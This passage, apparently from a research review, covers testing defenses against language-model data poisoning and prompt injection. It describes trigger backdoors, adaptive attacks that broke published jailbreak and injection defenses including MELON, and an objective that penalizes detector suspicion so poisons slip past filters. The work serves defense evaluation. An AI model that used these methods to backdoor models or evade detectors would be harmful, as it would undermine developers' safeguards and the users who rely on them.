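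Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentions of Reagan make the model favor Catholicism. This attack survived both the fully informed judge and paraphrasing, with half of its training data clean. The reverse, in which mentions of Catholicism make the model favor Reagan, worked much worse. The strength of the basic attack also varied unpredictably in a test of 30 public figures, so an attacker can't be sure it will work for a given goal. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything in the data.

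The attack was easier to find after training. When Draganov and colleagues asked models with the basic pro-Reagan poison direct questions, a judge model flagged something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations for a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on the backdoored models, since a questioner who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to use it.

### What happened to defenses against malicious prompts

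*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger comparison of simple and adaptive tests, using malicious prompts against 12 published defenses for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The papers that introduced these defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed lists of known malicious prompts or general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defense.

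Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with whichever of their methods seemed most likely to work. The automated methods repeatedly propose prompts, score them against the defended model, keep the best, and use the scores to propose better ones. One version uses gradients, one trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and one has a language model rewrite the most successful prompts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

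Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting marks part of the prompt with special delimiters to help the model keep to the user's task. Its attack success rate was as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks but above 95% under the adaptive search. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the separate detectors, let 71% of attacks through.

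Knowing the defense helped the attacker in one case. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the attacker knew the full method, the search found prompts that affected the model differently when it was asked for a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

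Gradients contributed little to these results. Nasr and colleagues say gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with words. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. A test that uses only gradient-optimized poisons might therefore also be too easy for a defense to pass.

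### Does the lesson carry over to poisoning?

Nasr and colleagues think so, and cite earlier work that broke defenses against poisoning and backdoors, but they did not attack any such defense themselves. The main reason to agree with them is that filters for training data and filters for prompts are both designed around known attacks, so an attacker can look for something harmful that they miss. Phantom Transfer shows that this can work for fine-tuning data.

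The biggest difference is that a poisoner has to train a model to test each attempt, while someone attacking a deployed model learns within seconds whether a prompt worked. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to build a highly successful injection against an undefended Gemini model. GCG, a widely used gradient search for prompts, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. If each query required a pretraining run like those in *Winter Soldier*, at 32 GPU-hours per run, the search would take about 8 million GPU-hours.

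For fine-tuning, the difference is smaller. The 250-update run on a 7B model described earlier takes about four minutes on a GPU that sustains $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, so 256,000 such runs would take about 16,000 GPU-hours, not counting testing the models. A company could do that many runs, and a search that learns from each result should need far fewer.

The attacker may also get only one attempt at the real target. A poisoned web page might enter a training corpus months later or never, and if the attack fails, the attacker doesn't learn whether a filter, deduplication or later training stopped it. But one attempt is enough if the attacker has practiced on a good substitute. For prompt injection, Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who tries many candidates on synthetic conversations and submits only the best one. A poisoner can practice similarly with public data filters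 and open training recipes, but it is much less certain how well the result transfers to a private model.

The order of moves can also favor the defender because, as with Nightshade, the developer can run a detector that did not exist when the attacker published the poison. This helps only if the detector works and the attacker could not have anticipated it. A developer who publishes a filter and keeps using it loses this advantage at the next crawl, since attackers can design new poison with that filter in mind.

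### What a test with heuristic poisons supports

Testing defenses on simple poisons is reasonable because these poisons already work and attackers need no machine-learning expertise to make them. Neither the expired-domain attack nor the 250 gibberish documents required an optimized poison. In direct comparisons on text, heuristic poisons have often been as strong as optimized ones or stronger. No one has shown an optimized poison that works on a large language model after full pretraining and safety training. A developer with a limited budget should therefore stop the simple attacks first, and a defense that does so is useful even if a better attacker could beat it. Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about prompt detectors, which they consider limited but still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

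The opposing case is that results on simple poisons put no limit on what a capable attacker could do. The inequality at the start of this section holds however many recipes researchers try, unless they have reason to think the recipes include the worst one. The lack of strong optimized attacks on language models could mean that such attacks are difficult, or that few people have tried them. Attackers also choose their methods after reading about the defenses, so the simple poisons that are common today may become rare once developers filter them out. A capable attacker doesn't have to be rich either, since the attacker in Phantom Transfer needed only a prompt, a list of words and a judge model.

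The first argument is about the attacks a developer is likely to face, and the second is about the worst possible attack. The first is a sound reason to deploy a defense, but it does not justify calling the defense robust, because robustness includes resistance to attacks that were not tested. The evidence from Phantom Transfer and from malicious prompts also suggests that the next attack to worry about is a recipe rewritten to avoid the defense. This takes far less compute than a bilevel attack on a full pretraining run, so a paper that tests neither has left out the easier attack.

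### A harder test at an affordable cost

Evaluators can make their tests much harder without pretraining a large model for every candidate poison. The step that takes the least compute is to test whether a poison gets past the defense separately from whether it changes the model. Running a data filter on a candidate takes no training, so an evaluator can generate thousands of candidates, discard those the filter catches, and train only on the rest. Phantom Transfer uses this method.

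The evaluator can then search over recipes for writing the poisons. A language model that has read a description of the defense can propose recipes, and short fine-tuning runs can score them, in the same kind of loop that Nasr and colleagues used for prompts. Fine-tuning is the best place to start because each trial is quick and the developer's starting model is often public. A defense that fails there has failed within its claimed scope if it was proposed for fine-tuning data, but if it was proposed for pretraining, the failure is a warning that calls for a larger test.

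An evaluator can test several poisoning recipes in one training run if each has its own trigger or target, as in Carlini and colleagues' CLIP experiment. The attacks might interfere with one another, so the evaluator should repeat the most successful ones in separate runs.

For an optimized attack, the evaluator can add the detector's suspicion score for each example, $s(x)$, to the attacker's loss as a penalty:

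$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) + \lambda \sum_{x \in P} s(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection. The evaluator can solve this approximately on a small proxy, for which even exact metagradients are affordable, and then test the finished poisons on a larger model. Where the detector cannot be differentiated, a method like Dataset Policy Gradient could use its score as part of the reward. A poison that fails on the larger model might have failed because of the defense or because it did not transfer, so the evaluator also has to train the larger model on the same poisons without the defense.

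Tests on larger models take less compute if training resumes from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. Two thousand updates are about 1.5% of the 130,000 in the 13B pretraining run from the earlier worked example. These short runs test poisons that arrive late in training, which can make them look stronger than they would be in a full run. That bias is reasonable when the purpose is to find weaknesses in a defense, but if a poison succeeds, the result needs to be confirmed in a longer run.

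Adaptive attacks need checks too. In Shi and colleagues' tests of eight defenses and three attack methods, the adaptive version matched or beat the ordinary one in 16 of 24 cases. In the other eight it did worse, probably because the defense gave the attack's search a noisy signal, not because the model was safe. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and report whichever does more damage. The attack must also work when the defense is off, because otherwise a detector gets credit for catching backdoors that would have failed anyway.

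The best headline result is the attack success rate after the defense, because a detection rate can be misleading when a small number of poisons is enough. If an attack needs $k$ poisons to get through and the filter catches a share $r$, the attacker has to place about

$$\frac{k}{1-r}$$

of them. A filter that catches 90% of the gibberish documents raises the requirement from 250 to 2,500. At 99%, it rises to 25,000. This assumes that the filter catches each poison independently, whereas an attacker who finds one wording that passes can often reuse it.

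A test with few training runs also has a wide margin of error. If an attack fails in all $n$ independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 63% for three runs and 26% for ten, and it applies only to the recipe tested.

Papers should also report how much compute the attacker used on proxies and failed candidates, how many models they trained, how many recipes they tried, and what they knew about the defense. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether the defense withstood a serious search or an afternoon's work. Nasr and colleagues go further and assume an attacker with a large amount of compute, arguing that a defense is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can beat it in a day. Few evaluators of poisoning defenses have the compute for a search that large at pretraining scale, so it is more important that they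 state the budget they did use.

"Robust to data poisoning" is too broad a claim for any of the defenses discussed here. A claim the tests could support would specify the poisoning recipes, the number and share of poisons, the training stage and the model size. It would also include the false-alarm rate, the attacker's budget, and whether anyone who knew how the defense worked had tried to beat it.
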